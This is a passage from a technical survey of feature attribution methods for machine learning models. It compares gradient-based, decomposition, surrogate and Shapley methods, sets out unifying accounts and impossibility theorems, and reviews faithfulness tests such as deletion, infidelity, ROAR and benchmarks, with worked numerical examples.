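In a nonlinear model, curvature in a single feature is enough to make gradient times input disagree with occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values, but those three can disagree with one another only when features interact. For example, f = x1² + x2 is curved in x1 but has no interaction. At (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives (8, 1), because the slope at x1 = 2 is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 2. The other three methods all give (4, 1), because each feature's effect doesn't depend on the other's value.

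Some of the agreement also holds in deep networks. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number and switches no unit on or off. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight line from zero to the input, so integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along that line, gives the same scores as gradient times input. Basic LRP gives these scores too, because an active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions has the same effect as multiplying slopes. According to the 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues, Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-ε matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, and that it also matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule if the network has no biases. Both results treat ε as negligible, and the second requires a zero reference.

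The small network used earlier to illustrate LRP, h1 + 2·h2 with h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), has no biases. At (1, 2) its gradient is (0, 3), so gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic LRP all give (0, 6). Occlusion, which removes features one at a time, gives (0, 4). Shapley values, which average over every order of removal, are (1, 5). These two results differ from the shared one and from each other because the features interact.

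In such a network, integrated gradients requires many gradient evaluations but gives the same result as a single one, including any noise from shattered gradients. Its advantage over gradient times input comes from biases, as in the capped sum, or from a non-zero reference.

### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, make a broader claim. They argue that eight methods all do what LIME does openly, which is to fit a simple model g to the original model f around one input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs used for the fit, and in the loss, meaning the error that the fit minimises:

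g* = the g in G that minimises E[ loss(f, g) ], averaged over the neighbourhood of x,

where G is the class of simple models, here linear ones. One loss is the squared error between the outputs. The other, gradient matching, is the squared distance between the slopes of f and the slopes of g.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normal noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normal noise | gradient matching |
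| Gradient | x plus normal noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | x multiplied by a random number that approaches 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | squared error |
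| Occlusion | one feature at a time | squared error |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them off. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the input, and the proof uses the fact that this average is the single list of slopes closest to those gradients in total squared distance. For integrated gradients, the copies lie on the line from zero to x, and the slopes are taken with respect to the fraction of each feature that is present, which introduces the factor xᵢ. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same neighbourhood but different losses. Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two methods' scores still converge as the number of copies grows.

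The account fits some rows better than others. It is misleading to picture integrated gradients as a simple model that imitates the original's outputs. All the copies lie on one line, and matching outputs along one line cannot determine a separate slope for each feature. That information comes from the gradients used in the loss, so the loss defines most of the method.

Occlusion fits even less well. In the capped sum, keeping one feature at a time gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a linear model fitted to them has slopes (1, 0.5), which are the scores for adding each feature alone. To obtain occlusion's scores of (0.5, 0), Han and colleagues fit g to the drop in output when the feature is removed. Under their own definition, a valid loss is zero only when g reproduces f on the altered inputs, and a model of the drops does not reproduce f here.

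Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT and LRP because these methods lack implementation invariance, whereas the best approximation to a function depends only on the function. This reason is sound, although basic LRP does qualify on ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input. They also exclude guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM because, they say, the maps are independent of the model. For Grad-CAM, this is hard to reconcile with the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, in which its maps changed along with the weights. Saliency maps that show absolute values are also excluded, since a method that never returns a negative number can't recover a negative coefficient.

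### No best explanation for every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem from this account. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in G can achieve over all inputs. If an explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood of x, then there is another neighbourhood of x in which its largest error is at least d(f, G).

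To prove it, we find the input where g* differs most from f and use the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The largest error on this line is the largest error g* makes anywhere, which is at least d(f, G), the worst-case error of the best model in G.

On the capped sum with both features between 0 and 1, the best linear model in this sense is 0.25 + 0.5(x1 + x2). It is off by 0.25 at (0, 0), along the line where the features sum to 1, and at (1, 1). Every other linear model is off by at least that much somewhere. The gradient explanation at (1, 0.5) is a model that always outputs 1. It is exact around that input but off by 1 at (0, 0).

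The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood may extend to a distant input, where a local explanation need not be accurate. Still, it implies that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to predict life expectancy from national statistics. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods that compare with zero (LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input) did best. When they added noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

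They propose choosing a method by a rule called model recovery, under which the explanation should return f if f itself belongs to the class G. With continuous features and a linear model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the coefficients wᵢ, while the other five methods fail because they return wᵢxᵢ. An experiment with linear regression on the life-expectancy data gave the same result. They therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous data, or integrated gradients without its final multiplication by the input. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for discrete features with more than two values.

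One of their arguments against on/off methods for continuous data is convincing. The function f(x) = sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and the reference x = 0, so a method that evaluates it only at those two points cannot detect that it varies between them.

The rule selects methods that measure slopes, so a user who wants contributions has no reason to adopt it. Gradient times input "fails" on the flat only because it returns contributions instead of coefficients.

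### Independent effects and interactions

Another unifying account starts from the output and asks how each method divides it. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand the model in a Taylor series around the reference b, which writes the output as a sum of terms such as c·(x1 − b1)²(x2 − b2). Terms with only one feature make up that feature's independent effect, ψ(i). Terms that contain exactly the features in a set S make up the interaction effect of that set, J(S). The output is then

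f(x) = f(b) + Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S),

and an attribution is a rule for allocating these effects:

aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ wᵢₛ J(S).

Here, wᵢⱼ is the share of feature j's independent effect that goes to feature i, and wᵢₛ is the share of S's interaction effect that goes to feature i.

Their example is a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the score is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects share an interaction effect of 2. Shapley values divide the interaction effect equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the whole interaction effect to each object, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9.

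Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which is the group weight α_T in the proof that Shapley values are unique. In the capped sum, the pair's weight of −0.5 is the shortfall that Shapley values split equally and integrated gradients splits in proportion to the features' values. Two more methods in the table at the start of this section also differ only in how they allocate this shortfall. Adding one feature at a time ignores it, and occlusion assigns the full amount to each feature.

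This explains those rows more clearly than the explanation based on neighbourhoods, but the Taylor series fails on the capped sum. Near (0, 0) the function is x1 + x2, so all the higher-order terms are zero and the series predicts an output of 1.5 with no interaction. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks and suggest replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. But as the approximation gets sharper, the series converges over a shorter distance from the reference. The group weights are safer because computing them requires only the model's outputs on subsets of the features, not derivatives.

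The paper proposes three principles for a fair allocation: a feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature, an interaction effect should go only to the features that take part in it, and their shares should add up to the whole effect. Occlusion violates the third by counting interactions repeatedly. Covering a patch and giving every pixel in it the same score violates the second, because a pixel can receive credit for an interaction it had no part in. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule satisfy all three. The principles don't specify how features should divide an interaction, so they give no basis for choosing between (0.75, 0.25) and (2/3, 1/3).

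Some of the fourteen reformulations also need to be read with care. For gradient times input, the paper treats the network as the linear function f(0) + Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ(x), whose independent effects are the method's scores by construction. In the study-room example, the slope for the book is 5, so gradient times input gives the book 5, although its independent effect in the real function is 3. The paper uses the same formula for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as for integrated gradients. That formula can describe a step between adjacent layers but cannot hold for whole networks, because the Rescale rule lacks implementation invariance.

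The fourteen methods include the decomposition methods and Grad-CAM, which the neighbourhood account excludes. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, RISE and meaningful perturbation are missing from the fourteen. Only integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and Shapley values appear in both accounts. Deng and colleagues' 2025 survey counts seven unifying accounts and treats the number a method fits as a sign of its theoretical soundness. Shapley values fit five and integrated gradients four. The survey rightly adds that fitting more accounts does not guarantee faithfulness, because rewriting a formula in several ways does not change what it measures.

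### When an attribution is no better than a guess

There is a strong case that complete methods give a good account of where an output came from. People also use them to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines this second use.

They frame it as a test between two claims about the model, for example that the output rises or that it falls as an applicant's income increases slightly. The user sees the attribution and accepts or rejects the first claim, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem is that for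 any test based on a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than a coin can do. It rests on these premises:

- The method is complete. It is also "linear", which here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
- The question concerns changes in a continuous feature within a distance δ of its present value, and part of the reference lies outside that range.
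- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any function that behaves as specified within the range and consists of linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The user relies on the attribution alone and wants a test that works for every model in the class.

A credit model with one feature, income, shows why the theorem holds. The reference income is 0 and the applicant's is 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. By completeness, SHAP and integrated gradients give income a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 in both models, although more income helps the applicant under the first and hurts under the second. The general proof uses the same construction for any pair of behaviours. It keeps the specified behaviour near the input and bends the function elsewhere until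 the difference from the reference has the desired value.

The same construction can give a feature a score of zero even though the output depends on it near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured outcome. The theorem does not strictly cover that case because it concerns continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a criterion has only two, applied or removed. The inference is still unsafe, because a Shapley value can also be zero when a criterion's effects in different subsets of the criteria cancel.

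The second premise is perhaps the easiest to reject in practice, because the analyst chooses the reference. If the reference lies within the range of changes in question, the score again describes the model's behaviour in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues also average over simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and put the rate at which the sign of the score contradicts the slope at x = 1 between 25 and 50 per cent. The rate depends heavily on the reference. For n = 2, it is about 31 per cent when the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, but about 2 per cent with the single reference 0.8, whose mean square is also within the paper's stated limits.

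Rejecting the third premise requires knowing something about the model. If the developer constrains a credit model so that its output never falls as income rises, the second model above is impossible. But then we can answer the question from the constraint alone, and the attribution adds nothing. If the constraint instead limited how sharply the function can bend, the attribution would add more information.

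Another option is to use a different method. The plain gradient is not complete, and the paper presents it as reliable for deciding whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model. A function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond any distance fixed in advance, so the gradient is reliable at one fixed distance for a whole class of models only if the class limits how quickly slopes change.

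Most users can drop the last premise. If they can run the model, they can raise the income slightly and see how the output changes. In the example, one extra query at x = 1.1 returns 1.1 from the first model and 0.9 from the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then querying the model repeatedly. Questions about several features at once or a wide range of values need more queries, but for one feature, users with access to the model seem to have little reason to infer the answer from a SHAP score instead.

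Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data, because the worst case might not apply to models that were not built to deceive. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, computed attributions for 20 test examples, and checked them against the effect of moving a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at identifying both the direction of the effect and the features that mattered. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was comparable to guessing on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know the effect of one pixel.

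The theorem does not change the original meaning of a complete attribution. In both credit models, the output is 1 higher than at the reference, and income accounts for the whole difference. But we can't infer from this how the output would change if income were slightly higher or lower.

### When an explanation carries no information about the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. The recipient knows that the model f belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees or all differentiable functions, and has seen the prediction f(x). Let F_predict be the functions in F that match f's prediction at x, and F_explain those that also have the same explanation there. Nearly any explanation rules out some functions, so they call an explanation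 informative only if F_explain is less complex than F_predict, not merely smaller.

They measure complexity by how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs x1, ..., xₙ, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. The average match,

R = E[ max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ],

is the Rademacher complexity. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) A class that can produce any pattern of outputs scores high, and a class with one function scores zero.

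For linear functions, the prediction and the gradient together determine f, so F_explain contains a single function and the gradient is informative. For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative at any input. We can give the function that best fits the random labels the required gradient at x by changing it only in a region around x small enough to miss all n sample points, so the fit is as good as before. The same holds for the class of all polynomials, and even for functions that stay within a small distance of a linear one but may wiggle steeply.

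SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from x, but it is still uninformative for the class of all decision trees. Interventional SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate the sample points in leaves so small that they contain no such inputs, and fit the labels there while still producing the given SHAP scores. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points, because a tree that uses all its leaves to fit the labels cannot also have the right average output.

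The paper's title is slightly misleading. These results depend on the class of functions that the receiver knows f to come from, and f itself can be arbitrarily simple. If a model is linear but the receiver knows only that it is differentiable, its gradient is uninformative by this definition.

A defender can therefore reject one premise, that the receiver knows so little. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative if the developer can guarantee that slopes never exceed some limit and never change faster than a rate β per unit of distance. The limit on the slopes alone would not be enough. For example, if the output is 0.6, the slope in some direction is 0.5 and β is 1, then the output a distance r = 0.2 further in that direction is within βr²/2 = 0.02 of 0.7. Without β, knowing the slope doesn't narrow down the output at that point. A developer who can't limit the rate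 for the whole model can instead certify that explanations change slowly within a stated distance of x, which is enough if the slopes are also limited.

The other premise open to objection is the definition of information. In the class of all differentiable functions, knowing the prediction f(x), or even the outputs at a thousand inputs, also fails to reduce the complexity, because one can alter any well-fitting function near those inputs to give the right values. Running the model and recording its outputs is therefore uninformative under this definition, although it yields true statements about what the model does, because the definition counts only knowledge that carries over to inputs the receiver has not seen.

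The paper's result on additive models shows that an attribution can be correct for one output and still be uninformative under the definition. If f is a sum of one-feature functions gⱼ, interventional SHAP gives each feature the value gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ, which is exactly how far that feature moved this output from the average. SHAP is still uninformative when each gⱼ can be a tree of unlimited depth. An applicant can learn from it how much her age counted in this decision, but nothing about how the model would treat someone a year older.

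Günther and colleagues are mainly concerned with auditing and regulation, where the aim is usually to learn something that applies beyond the input being explained. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and they doubt that current local methods could satisfy it without further information about the model. A regulator who accepts this argument could ask the developer for a limit on tree depth or a certificate of local stability along with the attribution scores. Someone would then have to check the certificate by testing the model or its explanations across the whole region it covers.

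## How faithfulness is tested

Nobody has a list of true scores against which to check an attribution for a deep network, because writing one would require already knowing how the network reaches its decisions. Even a fully known function may not supply such a list. The capped sum has a one-line formula, yet occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all score its features differently, because each correctly measures something slightly different. Researchers therefore test what should follow from the scores. For instance, changing a highly ranked feature should change the output.

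### How often methods disagree

Such tests are needed in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly looked at the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers were not comparable, since LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of the output. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

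Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the overlap between the top k features of two explanations A and B:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

Two methods that share three of their top five features have an agreement of 0.6. Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 in that study, where 1 means the same order. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86 per cent of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

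Low agreement between two explanations does not show that either is wrong. For the flat priced by bathrooms and floor area, the gradient and gradient times input rank different features first, so their agreement at k = 1 is zero, although both describe the model correctly. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and the other choices behind the scores.

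### Deleting the top features, or keeping only them

The most common test is pixel-flipping, also called the deletion test:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Remove the highest-ranked feature and record the model's output.
3. Remove the next one as well, record the output again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the outputs as a curve. The faster the curve falls, the more faithful the attribution.

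The area under the deletion curve summarises the result in one number, which should be low. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features from the top of the ranking down. Attributions score better when the output recovers quickly.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two single-step versions in 2020. Let R be the set of top-ranked words:

comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x without R),

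sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(R alone).

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered lowers the output. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone should keep the output up. (The name is confusing, since a low value means that the words suffice.)

The same explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. If R contains one of the two features in the capped sum at (1, 1), removing that feature changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. Keeping only that feature leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is also 0, the best possible. In the model that outputs 1 only if x1 AND x2 are present, either feature alone has a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible, and a sufficiency of 1, the worst possible.

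These tests perturb the input according to a feature ranking, so they favour attribution methods that also rely on perturbation. For a single feature, comprehensiveness is the occlusion score, so occlusion always picks the best feature by this measure. Sufficiency favours methods that score each feature by adding it alone to the reference. Meaningful perturbation directly optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

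All of these tests use only the order of the scores. On the capped sum at (1, 0.5), occlusion, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all rank the first feature above the second, so all four methods get the same test results regardless of how they divide the output between the features.

A curve can also fall steeply because removing the top-ranked pixels produces an adversarial example. On the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with a simple inpainting algorithm filling the gaps, flipping the pixels ranked highest by occlusion, integrated gradients or LRP lowered the class score much faster than flipping random pixels. With integrated gradients, the score fell by far the fastest at first, then levelled off. A photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog lost most of its score once 10 per cent of its pixels had been removed, but still looked almost intact to a person. The top-ranked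 pixels were those to which the network was most sensitive. With occlusion and LRP, the score fell more slowly, but flipping kept removing evidence until none was left.

Which method did better depends on what the attribution scores are for. Integrated gradients correctly identified pixels whose removal made the network's score collapse. But someone who wanted to know what in the picture made the network answer "dog" would learn more from the methods whose curves fell more slowly, and a test that counts only the first few steps would misrank the methods for that purpose.

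### The value that replaces a deleted feature

A deletion test, like occlusion, must replace the features it removes with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They repeated the test with different replacements, including random noise, a constant such as zero or the mean, the average of the surrounding pixels, shuffled pixels, and versions that kept part of the image's frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, and the same was true for a vision transformer. A researcher who wanted a particular method to win could therefore look for a replacement that favoured it.

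The instability occurs even in linear models, so it does not come from the complexity of deep networks. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion are the best possible methods if the test sets removed features to zero. If the test adds uniform noise to the features instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best.

In the flat example, setting a feature to zero has the largest effect on the price when that feature is the floor area, while adding the same small amount to each feature in turn has the largest effect for the bathroom count. The first test therefore favours contributions and the second favours slopes. Han and colleagues found the same split in their life-expectancy experiment.

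The order of the methods changed far less in the insertion test, across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. But Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80 per cent of the deletion score came before the images became unusual. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it gives higher scores to attributions that quickly turn this image into something the network can recognise. The stable order may therefore have little to do with faithfulness.

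Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information and keeps the image ordinary. None of the existing replacements they tested did both, and inpainting did not solve the problem either. With most replacements, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only replacement values. They propose an image optimised for each network so that the network's last layer before the output has little or no activation. They report a better compromise, but tailoring the replacement to each network makes results harder to compare between networks.

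### Infidelity

Deletion tests ignore the sizes of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses them. It treats an attribution a as a prediction of how much the output will fall under a change I to the input, and averages the squared error:

infidelity(a) = E[ ( Σ aᵢIᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ].

If the features are on/off, Iᵢ is 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the others, so the first sum is the total score of the removed features. Lower infidelity is better. The tester chooses the distribution of changes over which the expectation is taken.

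That choice decides the winner even on the capped sum. Removing the first feature at (1, 0.5) lowers the output by 0.5, removing the second lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 1. The infidelity of four attributions is then:

| Attribution | Scores | One feature removed at a time | Both removed together | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
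| LIME, weights favouring the input | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.037 |
| Shapley values | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.063 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.069 | 0 | 0.046 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score if the test removes one feature at a time, and every complete method does if the test removes all the features at once. The gradient, (0, 0), gets a perfect score if the changes are too small to bring the input below the cap, because the output then stays the same.

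Infidelity most resembles the surrogate family. For any given distribution of changes, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the least-squares solution

a* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ · E[ I · ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ].

This is the kind of regression that LIME runs, except that the fitted line must pass exactly through the model's output at x. No other attribution can have a lower infidelity on the tester's own changes than a surrogate fitted to them in this way. For the last column of the table, the best scores are (0.67, 0.17), with an infidelity of 0.028.

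When the changes are small random noise, the optimum is a smoothed gradient. SmoothGrad would therefore probably do well, although it had the lowest fidelity in Kiourti and colleagues' test.

### Retraining after removal

Deletion tests run the model on inputs unlike its training data, so the output may fall only because the input is unusual. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the top-ranked features, say 30 per cent of the pixels, from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the modified images and measures its accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels are the important ones, accuracy should fall much further than when a random 30 per cent are removed. Sarpong and Commey also describe the reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked features before retraining.

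The new model was trained on damaged images, so they are no longer outside its training distribution. But it is a different model, and it may have learned to use whatever information was left in them. The credit model from earlier uses an applicant's income in dollars and ignores a column with the same income in euros, so a faithful attribution gives the euro column zero. If we remove the dollar column and retrain, the new model learns to use the euro column and loses no accuracy, so the faithful attribution fails the test.

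ROAR thus measures how much information about the answer the remaining features hold. This makes it similar to perturbation with conditional removal, and it favours scores that describe the data over those that describe one particular model. It also takes a lot of computation, because every method and every percentage requires new training, and Krishna and colleagues point out that people who explain a model often cannot retrain it.

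The shape of the removed region can also leak information. If an attribution always highlights the dog, removing its top pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, is designed to prevent this. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the outline of the hole is hard to detect. It then tests the original model without retraining, which takes much less computation and evaluates the model being explained. ROAD is still a deletion test, though with a better-chosen replacement value, and Picard and colleagues' objection that any replacement favours some methods still applies.

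### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build test cases where the correct attribution is known. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) distinguishes tests on synthetic data from those that insert a known element, such as a mark that determines the label, into natural data. It notes that few such tests on tabular data cover methods designed specifically for neural networks.

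A mark planted in the data gives only indirect evidence about the model, because the model may have learned to predict the label from something else. An attribution that ignores the mark could then be right. It is safer to test attributions on a model that is known to use only certain features. The tests on grids of images with disconnected classification heads did this, as did Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of LIME on small decision trees.

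Such tests work best for checking whether a feature matters at all, since most methods should give zero to a feature that the model ignores. They are less neutral about how much a feature matters. If the planted model is linear, treating its coefficients as the correct attributions favours slopes over contributions, as Han and colleagues' model recovery rule does. If the features interact, as in the capped sum, the tester must decide how to divide the interaction between them before the correct attributions can be defined.

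### An intervention test inside a language model

Attribution scores can also be compared with the effects of perturbing a network's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP scores for the probes. They then increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely "wonderful" was relative to "awful" as the next word.

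For the 116 features kept, the size of the SHAP score was moderately related to the size of the shift, with a rank correlation of 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a probe with one hidden layer. The sign of the score was hardly related to the direction of the shift, with correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. The linear probe's plain coefficients predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410.

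Part of this failure comes from averaging the SHAP scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, a feature's mean score is its coefficient times the difference between its average activation in those sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to arbitrary.

Scores for single sentences are a fairer test. Among active features, they correlated positively but still weakly with the direction of the effect when a feature was switched off, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other probe. The correlations may also be weak because SHAP explained the probe while the effects were on GPT-2, which need not use a feature in the same way.

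Xie and Al-Moubayed also built test cases with known answers, by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to 100 neutral sentences and deleting the only sentiment word from 100 other sentences. They checked whether the scores picked out the internal features that each edit had changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for additions but only 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, which moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, without changing any of them enough to stand out.

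In the same experiment, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another better than with the measured effects, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The methods share much of their mathematics, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. Many of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed run several methods on each prediction, and they have reason to be cautious when matching results reassure them.

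### Benchmarks with many tests

Using many tests might average out each one's bias towards certain methods. The largest attempt at this in computer vision is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 17 methods, three of them based on attention, and 20 metrics. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness (including deletion, insertion, sufficiency, infidelity and ROAD), six measure stability, and three measure how simple the explanation is. The benchmark used ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three network architectures for each, for a total of 7,560 combinations.

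Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each metric and checked whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. For images, the metrics showed this agreement in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many references. They showed it in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, ordinary DeepLIFT and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. Most faithfulness metrics depend on a replacement value, so a method tied to a single reference may score well when its reference matches that value and badly otherwise. Averaging over references could reduce this effect and so explain the difference in agreement, but this is a guess.

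Disagreement was about as large for every architecture and dataset, so a researcher can't avoid it by choosing a different network. Earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM, depending on the set-up. A paper that reports one or two metrics can therefore reach almost any conclusion about some methods, even if its experiments are sound.

No family of methods performs best across the board in LATEC. Klein and colleagues name expected gradients, which earlier comparisons had left out, as the best performer overall. The metrics agreed on methods from several families, including a surrogate, a path method and a decomposition. Decompositions were split between the methods with agreement and those without, with DeepLIFT SHAP in one group and DeepLIFT in the other. Metrics can also agree that a method is poor, so agreement does not imply a good rank. Klein and colleagues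 also tested adding SmoothGrad's averaging to other methods. Hooker and colleagues had found that such averaging could improve results, but in LATEC it brought no substantial gain in faithfulness or stability.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) reached a similar result with a different collection of metrics. Most of the metrics ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next and correlated poorly with one another. The paper recommends measuring performance for each use instead of looking for the best method overall, with a small pilot study of many metrics followed by a detailed comparison of the few best methods. This is sensible, but it leaves open which metric to rely on when the pilot results conflict.

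### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take up that question. They first show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another with no noise, no sampling and no unusual inputs to blame. Their model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three attributions compete, and the deletion and retention tests use the top two features of each:

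| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. Occlusion produces the scores (12, 3, 2, 1), which get a perfect infidelity score because the infidelity test here also removes one feature at a time. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so this attribution ranks last on the other two tests.

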